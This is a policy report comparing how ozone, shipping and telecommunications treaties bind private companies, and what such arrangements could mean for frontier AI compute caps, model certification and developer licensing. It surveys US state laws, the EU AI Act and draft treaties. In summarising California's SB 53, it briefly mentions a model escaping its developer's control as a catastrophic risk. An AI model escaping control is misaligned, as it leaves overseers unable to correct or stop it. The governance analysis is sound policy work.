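# How treaties on ozone, shipping and telecommunications bind private companies, and what would carry over to frontier AI

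## How a treaty between governments binds a private company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The states that accept it, called its parties, must carry it out in good faith. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, bars them from citing their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A company is not a party, so if it does something the treaty forbids, any complaint other governments have is ordinarily against its home government.

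Private companies run most of the business in three industries that treaties have long regulated: the manufacture of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, merchant shipping, and telecommunications. They also build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties for frontier AI since 2023. Whether the older treaties offer a pattern for these depends first on how they bind companies that never agreed to them.

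### The chain from treaty to company

Treaties bind private companies through national law. After a government accepts an international obligation, its legislature passes a statute that turns the obligation into duties for people and firms. An agency issues licences, permits or certificates under the statute, and inspectors check on the holders. The agency or a court penalises those who break the terms. The table shows these steps for one company in each industry.

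| Company | International obligation | National statute | Licence or permit | Inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US maker of CFCs (ozone-destroying refrigerants and propellants), early 1990s | Montreal Protocol (1987): a ceiling on national production | Clean Air Act, with its 1990 amendments | Production allowance from the Environmental Protection Agency | Company reports and agency visits | Fines, with each excess kilogram a separate violation |
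| British shipowner | SOLAS (1974) on safety and MARPOL (1973/78) on pollution: standards for each ship | Merchant Shipping Act 1995 | Certificates from the flag state, the country of registration | Surveys, and checks in foreign ports | Detention of the ship, prosecution |
| US satellite operator | Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency: no private transmitter without a government licence | Communications Act of 1934 | Licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Reports to the FCC and monitoring of the airwaves | Fine or loss of the licence |

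In January 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four very small satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused it permission. Swarm paid $900,000 to settle with the FCC, which, unlike the ITU, has the power to fine companies.

Countries differ in how a treaty obligation enters their own law. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's legal duties until Parliament legislates. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many of them have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute. This difference matters less for regulatory treaties, because a judge cannot enforce a clause such as "each party shall ensure" some outcome against a particular firm until somebody has decided which firm must do what. Deep-sea mining is the nearest to an exception, because a company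 that wants minerals from the international seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority itself, though it also needs a state to sponsor it.

If a government ratifies a treaty but never pays for inspectors, its companies remain free to ignore the treaty's rules. A government can also act only against companies that are incorporated or operate in its territory, fly its flag, or want to sell to its people.

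### What a treaty may require of the state

Treaties also differ in what they require a government to do about its companies. The Montreal Protocol requires a result. Each party must keep its national production and consumption of the listed chemicals under a ceiling, but it can choose how, for example through quotas, taxes or a ban. A party that exceeds its ceiling is in breach, whichever factory was responsible and however diligent the inspectors were. To check compliance, other governments need one set of figures for each country and some reason to trust them.

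SOLAS and MARPOL set standards for individual ships, including requirements for lifeboats, fire protection and equipment for separating oil from water. Each state must apply these standards to every vessel on its register, and has much less freedom to decide what the rules say than a party to the Montreal Protocol. But an inspector in another country can find a breach by checking a particular ship against the same standards.

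Treaties on radio and satellites require governments to authorise private operators and to take responsibility for them for as long as they operate. The ITU's rules oblige a government to license private stations and to make the operators it has authorised observe the regulations. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes further by making states internationally responsible for private companies' activities in space, which require a state's "authorization and continuing supervision".

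Treaties often mix these forms. Since a 1997 amendment, for example, parties to the Montreal Protocol must also license imports and exports of the chemicals. But the distinction also applies fairly well to AI. A required result might be a ceiling on a country's total training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model, or the chips that supply it). A standard for each object would be a set of tests that every model above a certain size must pass. Authorisation would mean a licence for each developer and a regulator that continues to monitor how the developer uses it.

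### Who builds frontier AI, and which laws already reach them

Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places frontier development mostly in the United States and China. By estimates of training compute, even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall short of the frontier. Schwab and colleagues write that other governments must govern models made by companies that they "cannot license or tax". Large markets have more power than this suggests; the European Union, for example, can fine a foreign developer that wants European customers. But because frontier development is so concentrated, a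 treaty on how companies develop frontier models would have to work mainly through American and Chinese law.

In the United States the duties come from three states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more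 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

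SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". For a treaty, this clause matters more than the Act's modest fines. If a treaty body wrote a standard for testing models, every large developer would have to explain how it was responding, and a developer that wrote the standard into its framework would owe penalties for ignoring it. The clause gives an international standard a way into American law, but it doesn't make anyone adopt the standard, and a developer could still explain that it was doing very little.

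New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its thresholds and its clause on international standards match California's. The deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike California's law, the bill text from the New York State Senate also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is closer to a company registration than to a licence, since the statement names owners, addresses and contacts and the developer renews it every two years. Operating without one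 costs $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The institutions that carry out the Act are new. The state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration and the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor with independent audits and possible limits on the computing resources that AI companies use. Those limits would make it the first American rule of this group to restrict a quantity as well as demand disclosure.

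Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, provides for inspection by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Disclosure filings and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and safety frameworks and annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The auditors will be private firms paid by the companies they audit, an arrangement with a long and mixed history in shipping.

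Davis Wright Tremaine regard the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers run the same models in all three states and everywhere else. But the laws are a weak basis for carrying out a treaty. Only the federal government can make treaties for the United States, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul first signed RAISE. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. However, California and New York each allow the state regulator to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then satisfy the state by obeying the federal rule. If Congress carried out a treaty by statute, the federal system could absorb this part of the state systems without conflict.

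The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the most developed of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. On the timetable that the EU adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on sale before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. These rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China,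 and found a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models only in the EU.

Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this is closer to requiring permission before release than anything in the American or European laws, none of which makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before training or launching a model. But the Chinese rules mainly cover what a service may tell the public, so a treaty on catastrophic risk would have to add most of the rules it needs.

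Frontier AI lacks a treaty with limits or tests that governments must impose on companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits or tests for frontier models. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or deal with those companies through other measures.

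### Four views of what a treaty should do

One view is that governments should cap compute as they capped the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Scholefield and colleagues review a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that starts at 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Unlike the ozone caps, it counts compute per model rather than per country.

Others would certify and inspect AI models as ships are, under a common safety standard. Governments would issue or vouch for the certificates, and the countries where a model is in use would carry out checks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a body of this general kind, which would set standards and might monitor compliance, and compares it to the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy.

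A lighter arrangement would follow the telecommunications model. Each government would license and supervise its own developers and punish violations, while an international body would register and coordinate activities that affect other countries.

The last view is that none of these fits. Anton Leicht, as Schwab and colleagues present his argument, holds that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. Other sceptics would focus on voluntary codes and existing institutions.

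## The ozone model: national limits on what chemical companies may produce

People who want to cap AI compute see the Montreal Protocol as an encouraging precedent. Their argument is roughly that when a few companies make a dangerous product, governments can agree on a limit and know which firms have to obey it. Production could still move to countries outside the treaty, so they say the parties must also refuse to trade with those countries, which leaves a country worse off staying out than joining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites the American law that followed the Protocol as precedent for a government restricting its own private industry.

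The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. It needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, so it could not start with a group too small to have much effect.

### Production, consumption and the ceilings

Article 1 defines the two quantities that each party must limit. Production is the amount of a controlled substance that a country's factories make, minus what they destroy by approved methods and what chemical plants use up entirely as feedstock for other products. The 1987 text did not deduct feedstock. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. It measures how much of the substance becomes available in a country during the year, not actual use, so nobody has to find out who used it or when it escaped into the air. Chemicals inside finished products don't count, so a country that imports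 refrigerators doesn't add the refrigerant to its total.

Limiting production alone would have left importing countries competing for a shrinking supply, while limiting consumption alone would have let factories keep producing for export. The World Trade Organization staff chapter *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* similarly says that the double limit protected producers and importers, who would otherwise have overproduced or faced steep price rises.

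The first limits were mild. The 1987 text, available in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required industrialised countries to hold production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. For three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, it required only a freeze, from early 1992. In 1990 the parties moved the 50 percent step forward to 1995, as the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties shows, and agreed to phase out the chemicals by 2000. They moved the dates forward again in 1992. The amended text, in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, permits 25 percent of 1986 levels for the five CFCs in 1994 and 1995 and nothing from 1996, apart from uses that the parties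 agree are essential and some production for developing countries.

Article 3 sets out how to combine quantities of different chemicals. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, a number that compares the damage from a kilogram of it with the damage from a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 scores 1.0, CFC-113 (a solvent for cleaning electronics) scores 0.8, and halon-1301 scores 10. A country multiplies its tonnage of each substance by that substance's potential and adds up the results within each group to get the calculated level. Because the ceiling applies to the group as a whole, a country could make 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 in place of one tonne of CFC-11 without changing its total, so neither the treaty's negotiators nor the government had to decide which CFC was worth keeping.

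### A worked calculation

Take an invented country with a consumption ceiling of 50,000 calculated tonnes a year. It makes and trades two CFCs.

| | CFC-11 (potential 1.0), tonnes | CFC-113 (potential 0.8), tonnes | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 + 16,000 = 56,000 |
| Imports | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 |
| Exports to parties | 6,000 | 2,500 | 6,000 + 2,000 = 8,000 |
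| Exports to non-parties | 4,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000 |

Until the end of 1992, the country could subtract all its exports, so its calculated consumption was 56,000 + 6,000 − 8,000 − 6,000 = 48,000 tonnes, which is 2,000 tonnes under the ceiling.

From 1 January 1993, Article 3 no longer let a party subtract exports to non-parties. With the same trade, the country's consumption was now calculated as 56,000 + 6,000 − 8,000 = 54,000 tonnes, which was 4,000 over its ceiling. If its factories stopped making the 6,000 tonnes they exported to non-parties, consumption would fall back to 48,000. If they kept those customers, the country would have to supply 4,000 tonnes less at home, because each tonne exported to a non-party now counted against the ceiling.

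### Trade with outsiders, licences and reports

This accounting rule was weaker than a ban, and it was the only restriction the 1987 text placed on industrialised countries' exports to non-parties. Article 4 required every party to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. But it barred only developing countries from exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993, although industrialised countries made most of the world's CFCs. The 1990 amendments extended the export ban, with the same start date, to all parties that accepted them.

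Article 4 also restricts trade in goods. In 1991 the parties adopted a list of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. Parties that did not object had to stop importing them from non-parties. This threatened non-parties that exported appliances, even if they exported no CFCs. The parties also had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. A customs officer can tell very little from a clean board about which solvent the factory used, and in 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible.

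A country that had not joined could still avoid the trade sanctions if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had reported its data. A country that had joined the Protocol but not a later amendment, however, counted as a non-party for the chemicals that the amendment added.

The import and export licences that Article 4B has required since 2000 also cover used and recycled chemicals. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a government usually attaches quotas to these licences. The government gives each eligible importer or exporter a quantity for the calendar year and keeps the total within the national limit.

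Article 5 let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person delay each step by ten years, which moved their final date for CFCs to 2010. They also had a later baseline, which was the lower of their average consumption in 1995–1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. Some could therefore increase their use for years while industrialised countries cut theirs.

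Article 7 requires every party to report its production, imports and exports of each substance within nine months of the end of each year, with separate entries for feedstock, destroyed quantities and trade with non-parties. These figures are used to judge compliance. Governments compile the reports from data their own companies supply. The treaty's secretariat has no inspectors to send into chemical plants, which became important when illegal CFC-11 production appeared in the 2010s.

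### Dividing the national limit among companies

The United States wrote rules for its companies before the Protocol took effect. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), a regulation from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the system EPA set up in 1988, which gave each company allowances in proportion to what it had made or imported in 1986. A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for every kilogram it made, because the Protocol counted that kilogram under both ceilings. An importer needed only a consumption allowance.

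In EPA's example, a producer with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances can make only 15 kilograms. If it exports 5 of those kilograms to another party to the Protocol and proves it, EPA grants it 5 more consumption allowances, and it can use its last 5 production allowances. The rules therefore applied the Protocol's formula to each company. Unused allowances expired at the end of the period.

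EPA chose to regulate producers rather than users, as the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition agency, noted in comments on the scheme. This greatly reduced the number of firms EPA had to watch. The table shows baseline consumption allowances for CFC-11 from *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the federal regulation. The later columns apply the percentages in CustomsMobile's *Grant and phase reduction of baseline production and consumption allowances*.

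| Company | Baseline, tonnes | 1994 and 1995 (25%) | From 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 32,054 | 8,014 | 0 |
| Allied-Signal | 22,684 | 5,671 | 0 |
| Elf Atochem | 21,740 | 5,435 | 0 |
| LaRoche Chemicals | 12,696 | 3,174 | 0 |
| Six other companies | 2,802 | 700 | 0 |

Four companies held 97 percent of the allowances. *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists DuPont's baseline for producing CFC-11 as 33,830 tonnes, slightly higher than its baseline for consumption.

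Companies could trade allowances. A firm with an efficient plant could buy them from a firm with an old one, and EPA did not have to decide which plant should close. Under the 1992 rule, a seller gave up an extra 1 percent with each sale, so a company that transferred 100 kilograms lost 101, and every trade slightly reduced the national total. Producers and importers had to keep daily records and send regular reports.

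The allowances were free, and as they shrank, CFC prices were likely to rise and give producers a windfall. Congress responded with an excise tax from January 1990. The base rate started at $1.37 per pound and rose to $5.35 by 1995, and it was multiplied by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The tax also applied to imported goods made with the chemicals, even if none remained in them. These goods included circuit boards, which the parties to the Protocol decided they could not ban. Importers who couldn't show how much of the chemicals the factory had used paid a default amount based on the usual manufacturing method.

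The European Community limited its producers directly. A regulation of October 1988 held each producer to its 1986 level, and the European Commission divided import quotas among importing firms. Article 2 of the Protocol let the member states meet their consumption limits jointly, so a sale from a French plant to a German customer did not change the Community's total. The Community later ended CFC production a year ahead of the Protocol's date, again with exceptions for essential uses.

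Producers could also move production across borders. Article 2 lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another, provided that their combined output stays within their combined limits and both notify the secretariat. At first, only parties that had made less than 25,000 calculated tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could do this, but the parties later dropped that restriction. Transfers suited companies with plants in several countries, because a firm with two half-empty factories in different countries could close one and run the other at full capacity if both governments approved.

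### Paying for compliance in developing countries

The 1987 text promised developing countries help but created no fund to provide it. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which meets the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a refrigerator maker has to convert its production line to use a new refrigerant, the Fund can pay for the conversion. Industrialised countries finance the Fund, in shares based on the UN scale of contributions. Developing and industrialised countries have balanced representation on its executive committee. When the parties cannot agree on the Fund's finances and take a vote, the decision needs a majority of each group.

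The Fund also gives governments a financial reason to regulate their own companies. Since 2013 it has required any country that submits a new project on HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs, to confirm that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas.

In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty. This is 28 percent below the $965 million for 2024–2026. Only $360 million of this budget is new contributions. The other $335 million is unspent money carried over, which is part of the reason the total is smaller.

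### Results for the ozone layer and the climate

By the time of that meeting, the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the secretariat. Chemical plants still make some of these substances for use as feedstock, because the limits don't cover that use.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs remain in the air for decades after production stops. The Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries kept to the rules.

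The parties have since used the same method on chemicals that do not harm the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries weight each HFC by its effect on the climate, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and reduce the total in steps. Industrialised countries started in 2019 and must cut by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries started with a freeze in 2024 and must cut by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries starts in 2028 and must cut by 85 percent by 2047.

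The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. HFC consumption was growing by 10–15 percent a year in 2016, but world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Both projections depend on the parties later making much deeper cuts than they have so far.

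### Did the trade restrictions bring every country in?

By July 1992 the Protocol had 81 parties, accounting for over 90 percent of the world's consumption of CFCs and halons, according to the EPA. By 2009 every country had ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were decisive because, once most countries had joined, a country that stayed out stood to lose most of its suppliers and customers. The threat was so effective that the parties rarely had to carry it out.

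Taiwan is perhaps the best evidence for this. It could not ratify the Protocol because the UN does not recognise it as a state, yet it ended CFC production and imports in 1996, on the timetable for industrialised countries. Money from the Multilateral Fund cannot explain this, because Taiwan had no claim on it. But Taiwan exported electronics and appliances to the parties, and Article 4's trade restrictions exempted non-parties that complied in full with the Protocol. American pressure may also have mattered.

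Financial help seems to have mattered more than the trade ban in persuading China and India to join. Both declined in 1987 and asked for financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the Fund at a meeting in 1990. That meeting also extended the ban on exports to outsiders, so the timing alone doesn't show which change led them to join. But both countries made their own CFCs and had very large home markets, so they were less exposed to a trade ban than Taiwan was.

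The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of how much trade restrictions encourage countries to join. Its ban on trade in HFCs with non-parties does not start until 2033, yet 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026. The prospect of a ban may have persuaded some of them, but a ban that distant seems a weaker reason to join than the Fund's money, the long schedules for developing countries and the availability of other refrigerants. The trade restrictions probably did most to bring in exporters that depended on the parties' markets, while money and extra time seem to have mattered more to the largest developing countries.

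### Compute in place of tonnes

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the text of the treaty Miotti drafted with Wasil. Regulation would begin at 10^21 operations, and governments would prohibit any model above 10^24. They would also report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and negotiate to create an international agency that would verify compliance. The draft does not ban trade with states that stay outside the treaty, which is a serious omission if such a ban made the ozone treaty work.

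Scher and colleagues go much further. They too would ban training above 10^24 operations, and anything above 10^22 would need prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. They would prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to sit in declared facilities. Each government would send a central body a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. The draft resembles nuclear arms control more than the Montreal Protocol, under which governments report on themselves once a year.

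The draft's rules on chips are closer to the ozone model. It converts every type of chip into "H100-equivalents" according to speed, much as the Protocol converts every chemical into an equivalent amount of CFC-11. A council led by the United States and China could limit the total number of AI chips that companies make in a year. Governments could also use H100-equivalents in the Protocol's formula for consumption. A country would add the chips it made to those it imported and subtract those it exported to other parties. If a company imported 1,000 chips that were each twice as fast as an H100, it would add 2,000 to its country's total.

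The analogy is weaker in other respects. A ceiling on CFC production limits their use because an empty can of propellant has to be replaced, but a chip does calculations for years, so a limit on new chips would leave owners free to use the ones they had. Scher and colleagues therefore also want governments to find and register existing chips. A production limit would mainly bind Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, while a consumption limit would mainly bind the countries that buy them. Taiwan could not sign this treaty either, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

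Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to choose which companies to limit, as governments limited CFC producers. EPA's approach of regulating as few firms as possible would favour limits on the chip industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones, and two or three firms dominate the supply of their specialised memory. But China is building its own supply chain, and the more it succeeds, the less a limit on these firms would achieve. A government could instead give AI developers tradable allowances for training compute. If it based them on past use, as EPA did with 1986 output, the companies that had done the most training would get the largest shares. Neither draft does this. Both set limits per model, which avoids disputes over shares but would let a country train as many models as it liked.

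Both AI drafts would also set their first limits below what companies already do, whereas the Montreal Protocol began with a freeze at existing output and required a 50 percent cut over about a decade. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and California's law on frontier models starts only at a hundred times that figure. They point out that naval and nuclear treaties have also set limits below existing levels, and they want a margin for better algorithms, which steadily reduce the compute a given ability requires. But governments would be asking AI companies to give up far more at the start than they asked of CFC makers, some of which, like DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

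Another difference is that a compute cap is supposed to be temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed weapons and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The Montreal Protocol had little need for such conditions, since nobody expects to want CFCs again. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely proceed. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice for withdrawal, but Finke suggests four months for an AI treaty because an outsider might build a large data centre in about that time.

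Scher and colleagues propose that parties refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. Parties could normally still sell chips to each other, which Scher and colleagues see as a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centres, unless the parties decided to stop that too.

All of these measures restrict what outsiders can buy. The Protocol also restricted what they could sell. That would be harder to copy for AI, because much of what an AI company sells is the model's output, and software or an engineering design shows even less evidence of its origin than a clean circuit board did. The American excise tax dealt with this problem by making importers prove how a factory had made its goods or pay a default rate. Customs officers could collect that tax when a shipment reached port, but they couldn't do the same when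 a customer downloads code written by a foreign model.

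## The shipping model: certificates issued by a ship's flag state

A merchant ship can belong to a Greek company, come from a Korean yard and trade for years without visiting the country whose flag it flies. The same safety and pollution rules apply to it everywhere, because that country, the flag state, must certify the ship, and officials in other countries' ports can check the certificates. Proponents of certifying AI models this way argue that a common standard could apply to a model both in its developer's home country and wherever else people use it, without a world regulator.

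*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency where governments negotiate shipping rules, for combining common standards with accident investigation and audits. But the paper concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) borrows only the first step, registration. An AI agent would have to register before it could do business, much as a ship needs a flag before an international voyage.

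### What a flag state must do

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982) gives flag states their authority and duties. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, though there must be a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. On the high seas, a ship is, with few exceptions, under the authority of its flag state alone. Article 94 requires the state to control its ships effectively. The state must keep a register, regulate construction, equipment and crewing, and hold inquiries into serious accidents. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The state's rules must also conform to generally accepted international regulations, mostly the IMO's treaties.

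Under SOLAS, a cargo ship needs certificates for its construction, safety equipment and radio. MARPOL adds a certificate for oil pollution prevention. The US Coast Guard requires this certificate for American tankers of at least 150 gross tons (a measure of a ship's size) and other American ships of at least 400, if they sail to ports in other countries that have joined the treaty. These certificates last up to five years. MARPOL also obliges the flag state to punish violations wherever they happen, with penalties severe enough to discourage them. The American statute originally set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the US Coast Guard's *Marine Safety Manual, Vol. II*.

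### One tanker, from drawings to renewal

A tanker carrying 100,000 tonnes of crude oil might have a Greek owner, a Korean builder and a Liberian flag, which is an ordinary combination. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, statistics from the UN's trade and development agency, shows that yards in China, South Korea and Japan completed 91 percent of new tonnage in 2025. Greek companies own more carrying capacity than those of any other country, and Liberia has the largest register. A classification society, a private body that surveys ships, does most of the checking.

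| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Shipyard and classification society | The yard submits drawings. The society compares them with its own structural rules and, on Liberia's behalf, with SOLAS and MARPOL |
| Construction | Society's surveyor at the yard | Inspects steel and welds, and attends equipment tests and sea trials |
| Delivery | Liberian registry and society | The registry enters the ship. The society completes the first survey and issues certificates in Liberia's name |
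| Each year | Society's surveyor | Checks the ship's general condition and endorses the certificates |
| Second or third year | Society's surveyor | Examines the equipment and, as the ship ages, its tanks more closely |
| By the fifth year | Owner, repair yard and society | The owner puts the ship in dry dock. The surveyor examines the hull and measures the steel for corrosion before the society issues new certificates |

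If the surveyor finds a serious defect and the owner refuses to repair it, the society can withdraw the certificates and tell Liberia. The ship then cannot lawfully make an international voyage, and its owner will struggle to insure it. No Liberian official needs to board the ship at any of these stages.

### Inspectors whom the shipowner pays

Classification societies began in the eighteenth century, before the treaties existed, when London insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. Flag states later hired them because they already had surveyors in the world's ports. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) explains that a flag state may delegate the surveys and even the issuing of certificates, but remains responsible for both. Almost all EU members delegate some of this work, but they differ in how closely they check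 the societies' work.

The shipowner chooses the society and pays it. A strict surveyor can keep a ship in a repair yard for weeks, and the owner may then move it, and perhaps the rest of the fleet, to a competing society. In December 1999 the *Erika*, an ageing Maltese-flagged tanker with valid certificates from the Italian society RINA, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. French courts later convicted RINA of a pollution offence, along with the ship's owner and the oil company Total.

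Other pressures discourage leniency. Insurers and charterers avoid ships from societies with poor reputations, and port authorities publish how often they detain ships that each society has certified. The leading societies have agreed that an owner cannot escape an overdue repair by switching between them. Since the *Erika*, the EU has tightened its control of the societies it recognises and can now fine them.

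AI auditors will face the same conflict, for instance under the Illinois law that requires large developers to hire their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. It adds that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays for it. These precautions are sensible, but shipping also relies on people outside the contract, such as port inspectors, who can discover that a certificate is wrong, and insurers, who lose money if it is. AI auditing has few equivalents of either so far.

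### Duties on the operating company

The certificates described so far concern the ship. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the company's managers ashore as well as the crew. The IMO adopted the International Safety Management Code in 1993, and SOLAS made it compulsory from 1998 for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers, and from 2002 for most other cargo ships.

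The Code applies to "the company", meaning the owner or whichever manager has taken over running the ship. The company must write down its safety procedures, train people to follow them, analyse accidents and near misses, and name someone ashore who can take problems directly to senior management. The flag state or its classification society audits the company and issues a Document of Compliance, then audits each ship and issues it a Safety Management Certificate. If the company loses its Document of Compliance, all the ships that depend on that document lose their certificates.

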